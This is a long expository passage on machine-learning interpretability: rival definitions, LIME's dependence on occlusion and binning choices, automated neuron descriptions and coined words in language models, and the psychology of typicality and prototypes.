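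Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to the length of the shortest description of a model. By that standard, the million-row table does badly if its entries follow no pattern, because it has no description shorter than itself. They discuss lookup tables mainly under explainability, where they rank them lowest because a table can give the stored answer for each input but supports no general statement. By description length, the linear model does fairly well because its form is simple, though its 10,000 weights count against it. The names of its features make no difference to this measure, whereas anonymous features disqualify a model under Lipton's decomposability.

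### Knowledge, constraints and meaning for a user

The remaining definitions start from what someone wants to do with the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms the person understands. They argue that people need it when they cannot fully specify the problem. For example, a clinical system might aim to lower cholesterol but ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Such incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty, which people can quantify and reason about. They think nobody needs an explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences or when long experience has shown that a system works, and they give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

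Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define interpretation as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or those the model has learned. A French survey for the insurance industry, *Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020), explains that knowledge is relevant in their sense if it informs a particular audience about a particular problem. Murdoch and colleagues add two standards, predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the world) and descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned). They set out a framework because methods had multiplied with no common way to compare them. Of the definitions based on usefulness, theirs most clearly guards against a picture that looks right but has nothing to do with the model.

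Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability because it differs between domains. Usually, Rudin writes, an interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects expert knowledge of the domain. A constraint might force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain feature rises, or limit the model to a few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

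Rudin insists on constraints because an explanation added to a finished black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. On this view, the pictures don't make the network any more interpretable, and the lookup table has no constraint, since it can store any answer in any row. The linear model is constrained in that its features' contributions add up, but 10,000 features are too many to hold in mind.

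*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines interpretation by what an output means to a person who has to act on it. Research in psychology suggests that people encode information both as precise detail and as a simple "gist", and that they tend to decide by the gist. Broniatowski gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. By this definition, none of the three bird classifiers is interpretable until somebody connects its output to a decision, such as whether to report a rare species. The class picture might help somebody make that connection even if it misrepresented the network.

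Broniatowski uses "interpretability" and "explainability" in almost the opposite way to the physicists Gambhir and colleagues. For Broniatowski, an explanation is an account of how the system produced its output, and interpretation relates the output to a person's knowledge and goals. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding the inner workings and "explainability" for the link to existing knowledge. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues complain that papers on "explainability" are sometimes about "interpretability" and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

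### Verdicts on the three classifiers

Lipton and the physicists discuss versions of the first two cases themselves. The other verdicts below follow from the wording of the definitions.

| What interpretability requires | Lookup table with a million rows | Linear model with 10,000 named features | Network with one convincing picture per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can predict the results | Yes, with the table in hand | Roughly, if a few weights dominate | Unknown without an experiment |
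| People can understand a decision's cause | Barely | Yes, if a few contributions dominate | No |
| Simulatability | Yes for one prediction, no for the whole | No | No |
| Decomposability | Yes, row by row | Yes, if the names are accurate | No |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton's sense) | Yes, if training only copies answers into rows | Yes | No |
| Post-hoc interpretability | Not needed for single answers | Not needed for single weights | Yes in form, but without evidence |
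| Presentation in understandable terms | Yes for a row, no for the whole | Yes for a weight, doubtful for the whole | Yes |
| Relevant knowledge | Only about single cases | Yes, about which features count | Only if the picture is true to the model |
| Useful constraints on the model's form | No | Weak ones | No |
| Gist | Only with added context | Only with added context | Possibly, even if misleading |
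| Description of the mechanism | Yes, trivially | Yes | No |
| Understandable structure, apart from subject matter | Low | Fairly high, with or without names | Low |

The network does best under the definitions about presentation, but these share the mapping definition's weakness, which is that the picture could have come from an encyclopedia. The lookup table is an equally awkward case for the mechanistic definition, because its mechanism is completely known, but someone who has studied it for a week may still be unable to say anything general about how it classifies birds. The linear model does best overall but fails simulatability, which is what people most often mean when they call linear models interpretable.

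### What the disagreements are about

Some writers treat interpretability as a property of the model and others as a relation between a model and a person, but the two views overlap. Gambhir and colleagues make interpretability independent of data and domain knowledge, but they also call it subjective, because the user decides what counts as understood. Rudin's constraints apply to the model, but one reason to choose them is that they make it useful to someone. Even simulatability depends on how much time counts as reasonable. Lipton replies that human capacity is limited, so this vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for extreme cases such as a billion steps, which nobody will work through, though people may disagree about whether a hundred are too many. Zerilli (2022) rejects both views and treats interpretability as a property of explanations, so that to call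 a system interpretable is to speak loosely.

A second dispute is over whether being able to predict a model's outputs is enough for interpretability. Someone with the lookup table can predict every output and understand very little, while someone who understands Newton's law can tell that a planet may have a closed orbit without being able to calculate its position on a given date. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) reports a definition by the philosopher Henk de Regt that allows for this kind of understanding. He says scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Prediction has the practical advantage that it can be scored, and a poor score is useful as evidence against understanding. If people who claim to understand a classifier can't predict even its typical answers, they are probably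 mistaken, but if they can, they may only be relying on a good lookup table.

The choice between behaviour and inner workings matters most when two models compute the same answers differently. Rudin describes a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never receives a person's race. Because race correlates with both features in the data, a second model could imitate the black box closely with a rule based on race. A judge who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the black box uses race. A close imitation of a system's outputs is therefore not enough to show whether the system uses race.

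Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call a strict division between mechanism and behaviour misleading. Researchers must study behaviour carefully to find out what needs a mechanistic explanation, and unusual errors can reveal which algorithm a model uses. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts to discover. Biologists describe a neuron firing as a single event when they study the brain and as the opening and closing of ion channels when they study the cell, and both descriptions are mechanistic. If networks are similar, two researchers could give different but equally good accounts of the same classifier if one wanted to control it and the other wanted to predict how it would handle new inputs.

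Some definitions allow degrees and others set a threshold. Miller defines interpretability as a degree, and both Rudin and the physicists describe a spectrum. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo specify when a method is interpretable, and Lipton's strictest sense requires that a person can grasp the entire model. Degrees describe the three bird classifiers better, since each is partly interpretable. But laws need thresholds. Broniatowski cites an American rule that requires a lender refusing credit to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered. A court cannot apply such a rule without deciding how much disclosure is enough. Broniatowski also quotes a threshold from Gilpin and co-authors that depends on the audience, under which an explanation is good when people can no longer keep asking why.

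### Whether the term is circular or dispensable

Palacio and colleagues argue that many of these definitions are circular because they define "explanation" by "interpretation" or "understanding" and leave those words undefined. Dictionaries do much the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim took their definition from Merriam-Webster, where to interpret means to explain or to present in understandable terms, so a reader who did not know what counts as an explanation would learn little from it.

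Palacio and colleagues think this does practical harm, and cite research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack, and others soon showed that many of the defences did not work. To avoid a similar outcome, Palacio and colleagues start from facts about a model that nobody disputes, such as the value of a weight or a gradient. They define an explanation as a description of such facts that helps people understand something related to them, and an interpretation as the assignment of meaning to that explanation. For example, someone might interpret high values on a chicken's beak as a sign that the classifier detected the beak and connects it with chickens.

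This gives the chain of definitions a starting point but leaves "understand" undefined. The charge of circularity also applies to some rival definitions more than others. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo's definition uses no word for understanding, and researchers can carry out an interchange intervention without settling what an explanation is. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that explanation is still hard to define formally and propose to work towards a definition through experiments.

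In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan goes further and questions whether the concept deserves its importance. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical definition has captured it. Krishnan also argues that people confuse causes with justifications. A list of a network's activations does not justify its output, just as a list of the neurons that fired in a colleague's brain would not justify the colleague's answer. Above all, people usually want interpretability in order to achieve another goal, such as avoiding discrimination. Krishnan recommends pursuing that goal directly, because treating interpretability as the problem hides other solutions. For instance, a bank could test its loan decisions for unequal treatment without interpreting the model. Pedeferri (2021) notes in a summary of the paper that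 Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of incompleteness suggests a reply to Krishnan. Direct tests work only for goals that somebody has specified. Nobody had thought to test whether the horse classifier relied on copyright tags, and researchers discovered that it did only by looking at what it responded to. Krishnan's advice is sound when people know what they are worried about, but it gives them no method for finding faults they have not imagined.

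Erasmus and colleagues reply that other solutions may exist, but that this is no reason to stop defining the term, especially when so many writers confuse it with related terms. In their view, neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of science. Philosophers have long held that one can explain an event by deducing it from laws and observations, and one can deduce a network's output from its weights and its input. Their example is a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. A full list of its weights and calculations explains why it called one image dense. Adding a million more weights would make the explanation longer and harder for people to understand, but it would still be an explanation.

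Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Suppose an explanation of the mammogram network refers to a variable v, and researchers find that v stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray. Replacing v with those words gives a new explanation with the same structure, which a radiologist can follow. One can also interpret an explanation by narrowing the range of inputs it covers. If a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, a simpler explanation for positive inputs is that it returns the number unchanged.

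That second example also limits Rudin's claim that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. The simpler rule is right for every positive number. It is incomplete, but this does no harm as long as the user knows where it stops applying.

The account by Erasmus and colleagues depends on understanding as much as the others do, and they accept that people differ in what they understand. But applying it only involves checking whether a given person understands the second explanation better than the first, which is easier to establish than whether a model is interpretable in general. The two explanations must also be demonstrably related, for example because one approximates the other or because their structures match. A picture of a sparrow by itself has no such relation to the network. It could become part of an interpretation if somebody used it to make a claim, for instance that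 the network gives high scores to birds with this bill and this breast, and then showed that the claim follows at least approximately from what the network computes.

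## Choosing the domain in which to explain

To claim that a network gives high scores to birds with a certain bill, somebody must first choose to describe its behaviour in terms of bills. The network receives only pixel values, and one could equally describe its behaviour in terms of colours, patches of the photograph or whole example pictures. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, call such a choice of terms an interpretable representation, which translates the raw input into pieces of information that people can understand. It is in effect the interpretable domain of the mapping definition, in a form that a program can use.

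The choice of domain determines what an explanation can show. If the domain consists of regions of a bird photograph, an explanation can identify the region containing the bird's head but cannot separate the head's colour from its shape, because the region contains both.

A domain is interpretable to someone who can recognise its pieces and imagine the input with a piece missing or changed. The second condition matters because most explanations are comparisons. For example, saying that the word "dull" made a program classify a review as negative means that the review would have seemed less negative without it. A single pixel in a photograph meets neither condition, because nobody can tell what it depicts or how removing it would change the photograph's meaning.

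Both conditions depend on the reader, so Sokol and Flach recommend designing the representation for a particular problem and audience, ideally with a person involved. They concede that this is hard to do at scale.

| Domain | What it can express | What it loses | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Exactly where in an image the influence lies | What the pixels depict | The ability to recognise the object and guess which of its properties matters |
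| Image regions | Which part of a scene mattered | Colour, texture and shape as separate factors | Regions that match things the reader would name |
| Words | Which words affected the classification of a text | Word order, unless phrases count as pieces | Fluency in the language |
| Table columns | Which measured quantity mattered, and in what range | Differences between values in the same range | Knowledge of what the column measures |
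| Named concepts | Properties with no fixed place, such as "striped" | Anything that is not on the list of names | The same understanding of each name as the people who labelled the data |
| Example passages | Whole cases, including ones that are hard to describe | Which feature of the passages matters | The ability to see what the passages have in common |
| Natural-language descriptions | Rules, combinations and exceptions | Exact degrees, and whatever has no word | Evidence that the description fits cases not shown |

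Pixels and example passages are the model's actual inputs, so an explanation that uses them doesn't risk mistranslating them, but the reader has to work out what they have in common. Names and descriptions tell the reader what the inputs have in common, but can be wrong.

### Covering parts of a photograph

Many methods explain a prediction by switching off pieces of the input. LIME, one of the most widely used, first cuts the input into pieces and represents it as a list with a 1 for each piece. It then switches off random selections of pieces by changing their 1s to 0s, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weight of each piece in the linear model is its influence on the prediction.

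With text, a zero can mean that the program deletes the word, because text classifiers accept inputs of any length. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the program has to cover a region with something, and LIME uses the region's average colour.

Sokol and Flach show that the colour used to cover parts of an image can greatly change a network's prediction. A network classified a photograph as an Eskimo dog with 84 percent probability. They divided the photograph into 11 regions and covered all but one. The probability was still 78 percent when they filled each covered region with its average colour, 56 percent when they gave each a different random colour, and 15 percent when they used black. Average colours leave a blurred mosaic of the original, and even random colours preserve the outlines between regions, so the covered regions still provided information. Someone who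 used average colours might therefore wrongly conclude that the one visible region was nearly sufficient for the classification.

Black is not neutral either, because a dark picture with one patch of dog is unlike an ordinary photograph. This may account for part of the fall. A model may also associate a colour with a class, such as blue with the sky.

How a program divides the image also matters. Sokol and Flach divided photographs into between 5 and 40 regions and covered increasing numbers of them, using 100 random patterns at each step. They measured how far the network's probability for its original answer moved. Covering regions with their average colours hid less than any other covering they tried, and the gap widened as the regions became smaller. A small region usually has nearly uniform colour, so its average looks almost the same as the original. The single fixed colours all performed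 about equally well. Programs that divide images along edges may also split one object into several regions or join it to its background. Dividing the image around whole objects gives more meaningful regions but is harder to automate.

These results led Sokol and Flach to question a famous demonstration of LIME, in which a classifier appeared to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs by the snow in the background. LIME covered each region with its average colour, which for snow is off-white, so a covered region of snow still looks like snow. The influence LIME assigned to each region is therefore unreliable. But this flaw would tend to hide the influence of snow, so it gives no reason to think that the classifier ignored the background.

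### Two splits of one column

Even in a table, where columns often have readable names, LIME has to convert a number such as age into a feature that is either on or off. It splits the column into ranges and marks a value "on" if it falls in the same range as the value for the person whose prediction needs explaining, and "off" if it falls in any other range.

Suppose a model uses age alone to decide whether a patient is at high risk of heart disease. It returns 1 for anyone aged 40 or over and 0 for anyone younger. We want to explain its answer of 1 for a patient aged 45, using a sample of six patients:

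| Age | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sokol and Flach derive a formula for the weights that a bare-bones version of LIME would find. With one column, it reduces to

influence = (average output inside the patient's range) − (average output outside it)

Splitting the column at 40 and 60 puts the patient in the range 40 to 59. The outputs inside that range are 1 and 1, and those outside are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the influence is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Splitting it at 30 and 50 puts the patient in the range 30 to 49. The outputs inside that range are 0 and 1, and those outside are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the influence is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25.

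The first explanation is that the patient's age raised the predicted risk, and the second is that it lowered it. Both explanations use the same model, patient and sample. The second split goes wrong because its range includes ages on both sides of 40, where the model's prediction changes.

The influence also depends on which patients are in the sample. If we add four more patients aged 25, the average outside the range of 30 to 49 falls to 3/8, and the influence changes from −0.25 to +0.125. Someone who wanted a particular explanation could therefore get it by choosing whom to include. Sokol and Flach show that such manipulation is possible in general.

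A single split at 40 would give an influence of +1 and describe the model perfectly. To find such splits, Sokol and Flach recommend looking at the outputs as well as the values in the column. LIME's usual split ignores the outputs and puts a quarter of the data in each range. Sokol and Flach compared this split with decision trees, which choose splits that separate different outputs, on four public data sets about wine, breast cancer, house prices and diabetes. The trees needed far fewer ranges to group similar outputs equally well. The test used the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so it shows that trees find the boundaries in data, and a model's boundaries should be no harder to find. But a boundary that is faithful to the model may mean little to the reader, as a doctor might be puzzled by "over 41.7" but find "over 40" natural.

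### Passages and descriptions for units in language models

Explaining a unit inside a model also requires choosing a domain. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each neuron produces a number called its activation at every token. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and select the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. These passages represent the neuron, much as pictures can represent a unit in an image model. A second language model can then use the passages to write a description, such as "mentions of the Titanic".

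Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such descriptions of neurons on an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison was random text. In the simulation test, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Switching a neuron off makes the language model's predictions worse. Where the neuron was strongly active, substituting the simulated activations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

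A description can easily pass a detection test against random text. If a neuron responds to shipwrecks and its description mentions only ships, random passages will rarely expose the mistake, because few of them concern ships. Simulation is stricter, since the description must be good enough to predict roughly how strongly the neuron responds to each token. If text written from the description activates the neuron, the description covers one thing the neuron responds to, but there may be others.

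The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead because they come from one end of its range. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron whose strong activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also attributed unrelated functions to the neuron, but inspection showed that it was often firing where "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

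When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. On ordinary text, then, a description of the strong activations covers most of what the neurons contribute. But testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers also want to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text gives little assurance about such situations.

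A signal's meaning can also change with its strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its internal activations at four different strengths. The examples that activate a signal most strongly therefore need not reveal what it does when it is weaker. However, Hewitt built this case deliberately, and it concerns a pattern across many neurons, so it does not show that ordinary neurons behave this way.

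Passages also show only what makes a neuron fire, not what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to combine software and scripture if we look only at its inputs, but its output is clearly about the name "John".

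Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the J-lens, a method that translates a model's internal states into words the model is ready to produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that only a privileged part of a model's internal representations is available for verbal report, while a much larger amount of processing is automatic. A domain made of words may therefore suit some of a model's states much better than others. The lens can also introduce errors, because it averages the effects of small internal changes over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy positions corrupt the average.

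In any domain, reading well is only weak evidence that a description is correct. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

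### Whether one neuron has one meaning

A short description can represent a neuron only if the neuron's behavior is simple. For years, many researchers thought most neurons' behavior was too complex. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) cited one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler features.

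Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that this was largely a misreading. Goodfire's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related functions, and the researchers did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The two projects used different models and methods, so the higher figure does not show improvement on the same measure.

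Cammarata's explanation is that neurons grow by generalizing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of inputs might think them unrelated. The 90 percent figure therefore depends on judgement, because somebody has to decide whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job. Cammarata accepts that the number changes with this decision and with how many weak activations one includes.

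Shone and Dunlap instead asked how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once, and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The result supports Cammarata's view but does not confirm the 90 percent figure, since a neuron that adds one concept may still fire in a wide variety of situations. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, found that most neurons had either one function or one that far outweighed the rest, and that some were genuinely polysemantic.

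Some independent evidence supports working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

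A model can be too complex to understand even if each of its neurons is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one step, even if every description were perfect. Explaining one answer may require far fewer. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 percent claim separately and has not yet published a result.

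### New words or human concepts

All these descriptions use existing words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that existing words are not enough, because machines and people divide up the world differently. Its best evidence is an earlier study in which Kim, Lisa Schut and others extracted concepts unknown to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

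Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts because people assume too much when a label is familiar. If researchers find a neuron that tracks the mood of a text and call it the "sentiment" neuron, they will tend to overlook cases where it doesn't match what people mean by sentiment. A new word makes it clearer that they still have to find out what it means. People can also use the new word in ordinary sentences, for example to ask for an answer that is good in the machine's sense but short.

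Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words might do the same job, but argue that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to define the word each time. They also argue that the gap won't close as models improve, because a system that surpasses people will probably have more concepts that people lack.

Creating a word means adding a new token to a language model and training only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, Gemma scored its own answers, and a new word was trained to stand for the difference between the best and the worst. Gemma later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested to be extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested to be extremely not good. The word had some effect, but we can learn little from a gap of 0.6 about what Gemma counts as good.

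In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including flattering, short and incorrect ones. On average, using a word closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and used the summary in place of the word. The summaries closed 83 percent of the gap.

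This test shows whether a description controls the model, which is different from whether it informs a person. The summary for "incorrect" closed 127 percent of the gap, so it worked better than the training examples. But its instructions were to give random words or strings of characters and to avoid complete sentences, so a reader would hardly guess from it that the word meant "wrong".

The model also gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini. "Lack" does not mean "brief" to people, so it fails the requirement of sound translation even though it works as an instruction.

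The alternative is to train models to use human concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then bases its answer on them. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how an expert can change the answer by correcting a concept, for example by changing a bird's wing colour from blue to red. The expert needs no new vocabulary, but training requires concept labels. Expert labels are expensive, and language models that write them may introduce irrelevant or imprecise concepts.

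Restricting a model to named concepts can also reduce its accuracy, and some later designs loosened the restriction to recover the lost accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead enlarges the vocabulary. Its model, Steerling, has more than a hundred thousand concepts, and the aim is to reach millions. A larger vocabulary leaves less out, but no reader can check a hundred thousand names, and what a concept represents in the model may differ from what readers take its name to mean.

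New words avoid that false familiarity, but people have to learn them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that the learner must be able to grasp the concept, and the four people who learned AlphaZero's concepts were among the best chess players in the world. The three researchers also concede that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. Someone who studies one model for years might find it worthwhile to learn new words. But a bank that has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan needs words the applicant already knows, so it has reason to choose a model whose decisions those words can describe accurately.

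## What a prototype is and why it might explain a class

A researcher can show an example of a class instead of describing the class in words. Psychologists have long studied whether one example can stand for a whole class, because people use many categories, such as "bird" and "furniture", that they find hard to define.

### What makes a member typical

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and psychologists call this quality typicality. These judgements conflict with the view of Plato and Aristotle, who thought that categories had strict conditions for membership, so that no bird could be more of a bird than another. *Categorization* (Lupyan, 2026) reports that typicality affects how people reason. People who learn that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans readily conclude that all birds do, but they are less ready to do so if they learn the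 same fact about penguins.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, investigated what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They took 20 items from each of six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit. The furniture ranged from a chair to a telephone. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Rosch and Mervis asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. If 15 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, for example, wheels would add 15 points to the family resemblance of each of those vehicles.

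Ranking the items by family resemblance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories. The typical members were those that shared the most with the rest. Yet four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. For fruit, the attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things.

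Rosch also argued that membership itself can be a matter of degree. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg tested this in *Natural categories* by asking 30 Princeton students, in two sessions, which items belonged to which categories. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items such as bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. But a category with a clear boundary can still have more and less typical members. Lupyan notes that people find a triangle with three equal sides more typical than one with three different sides, although both meet the definition.

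### Summaries or remembered examples

These findings leave open what people store in memory. Lupyan describes a 1968 experiment in which Posner and Keele taught people to classify patterns of dots. They made each pattern by shifting the dots of an original, such as a triangle, that they didn't show. Later, people classified the unseen originals better than new distortions of them, and almost as accurately as the patterns they had studied. Prototype theorists concluded that people form a summary of each category and compare new things with it.

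Exemplar theorists think people could do this without a summary. In their view, people remember individual examples, or exemplars, and classify a new thing by its similarity to them. The hidden original is easy to classify because it resembles many remembered patterns. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reports experiments designed so that the two theories predict different results.

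In one experiment, 32 volunteers learned to sort nine cards into two sets by guessing and then hearing whether they were right. The cards showed geometric figures that differed in colour, form, size and number. Four digits can describe each card. For example, the first digit is 1 for red and 0 for green.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

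In set A, the more common value of every feature is 1, so the prototype is 1111, which was not among the nine cards. Card 1110 differs from it in one feature and card 1010 in two, so someone who compares cards with the prototype should find 1110 easier to learn. But 1010 is one feature away from two other A cards and no B cards, while 1110 is one feature away from one other A card and two B cards. Someone who compares cards with other cards they remember should find 1010 easier.

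Medin and Schaffer's formula makes the exemplar prediction exact. Suppose each difference between two cards multiplies their similarity by 0.3. Identical cards then have a similarity of 1, cards with one difference 0.3, and cards with two differences 0.09. A card's support for set A is its total similarity to the A cards divided by its total similarity to all nine cards. This gives 0.85 for 1010 and 0.71 for 1110.

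As exemplar theory predicts, the volunteers made fewer errors on 1010 than on 1110 while learning, with averages of 3.3 and 4.9, and the difference was statistically significant. They also did better on 1010 in the test that followed, but that difference could have been due to chance. The task was hard enough that 13 of the 32 volunteers never got through all nine cards without a mistake, though they too found 1110 harder.

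The two studies are compatible. Rosch and Mervis studied which members of a category come to seem typical, and said they were not proposing a theory of how people learn categories. Exemplar theory may even explain their result. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Robert Nosofsky explores the idea that an item seems typical when its similarities to all the remembered members have a large sum.

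In some categories, however, typicality depends little on resemblance. Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people form for a purpose, such as "things not to eat on a diet". Lupyan reports that a food's calories determine how good an example it is. The best example is therefore close to an ideal, a food with as many calories as possible, even if most foods in the category have far fewer.

### Five things called a prototype

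Rosch and Mervis listed several meanings of "prototype", including an abstract summary of a category and a member that people compare other items to. Machine learning has added others, including the average of a class, its densest point, its most central member, the input that most strongly activates a model, and a vector that a model learns.

The average, the most central member and the densest region of a data set can all differ, as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 show. Their average is 4, which is not a member. The most central member, or medoid, has the smallest total distance to the others. If we square the distances, the totals are 86 for 1, 66 for 2, 54 for 3 and 194 for 10, so the medoid is 3. (Without squaring, 2 and 3 tie.) We can find the densest region by counting the members within a distance of 1 from each number, including the number itself. The count is three for 2, two for 1 and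 for 3, and one for 10, so 2 is in the densest region. This result depends on the distance we choose, since 1, 2 and 3 all tie within a distance of 2.

None of these calculations involves a model. Now suppose a classifier has learned to tell this class from a class of negative numbers, and gives each number x the probability

p(class | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The probability is 0.73 for 1, 0.88 for 2, 0.95 for 3 and more than 0.9999 for 10. Of these members, the model gives the highest probability to 10, the one farthest from all the others. A search over all numbers would go past 10 and never stop, because the probability keeps rising. Another classifier might give its highest probability to 2 and lower ones to numbers farther away, but the average, the medoid and the densest point would stay the same, since they depend only on the data.

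Some classifiers also store vectors and compare each input with them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes designs in which the network learns these vectors as weights during training. In the example, training might produce a stored value of 2.4, which nobody could calculate from the four numbers alone.

| Sense of "prototype" | Result for 1, 2, 3, 10 | Is it a member of the data? | What it describes |
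|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | Not necessarily | The data |
| Densest point | 2 | Not necessarily | The data |
| Most central member (medoid) | 3 | Yes | The data |
| Input that most excites the model | 10 among the members, no limit otherwise | Only if the search covers nothing else | The model |
| Learned vector | Depends on the training | Not necessarily | Part of the model |

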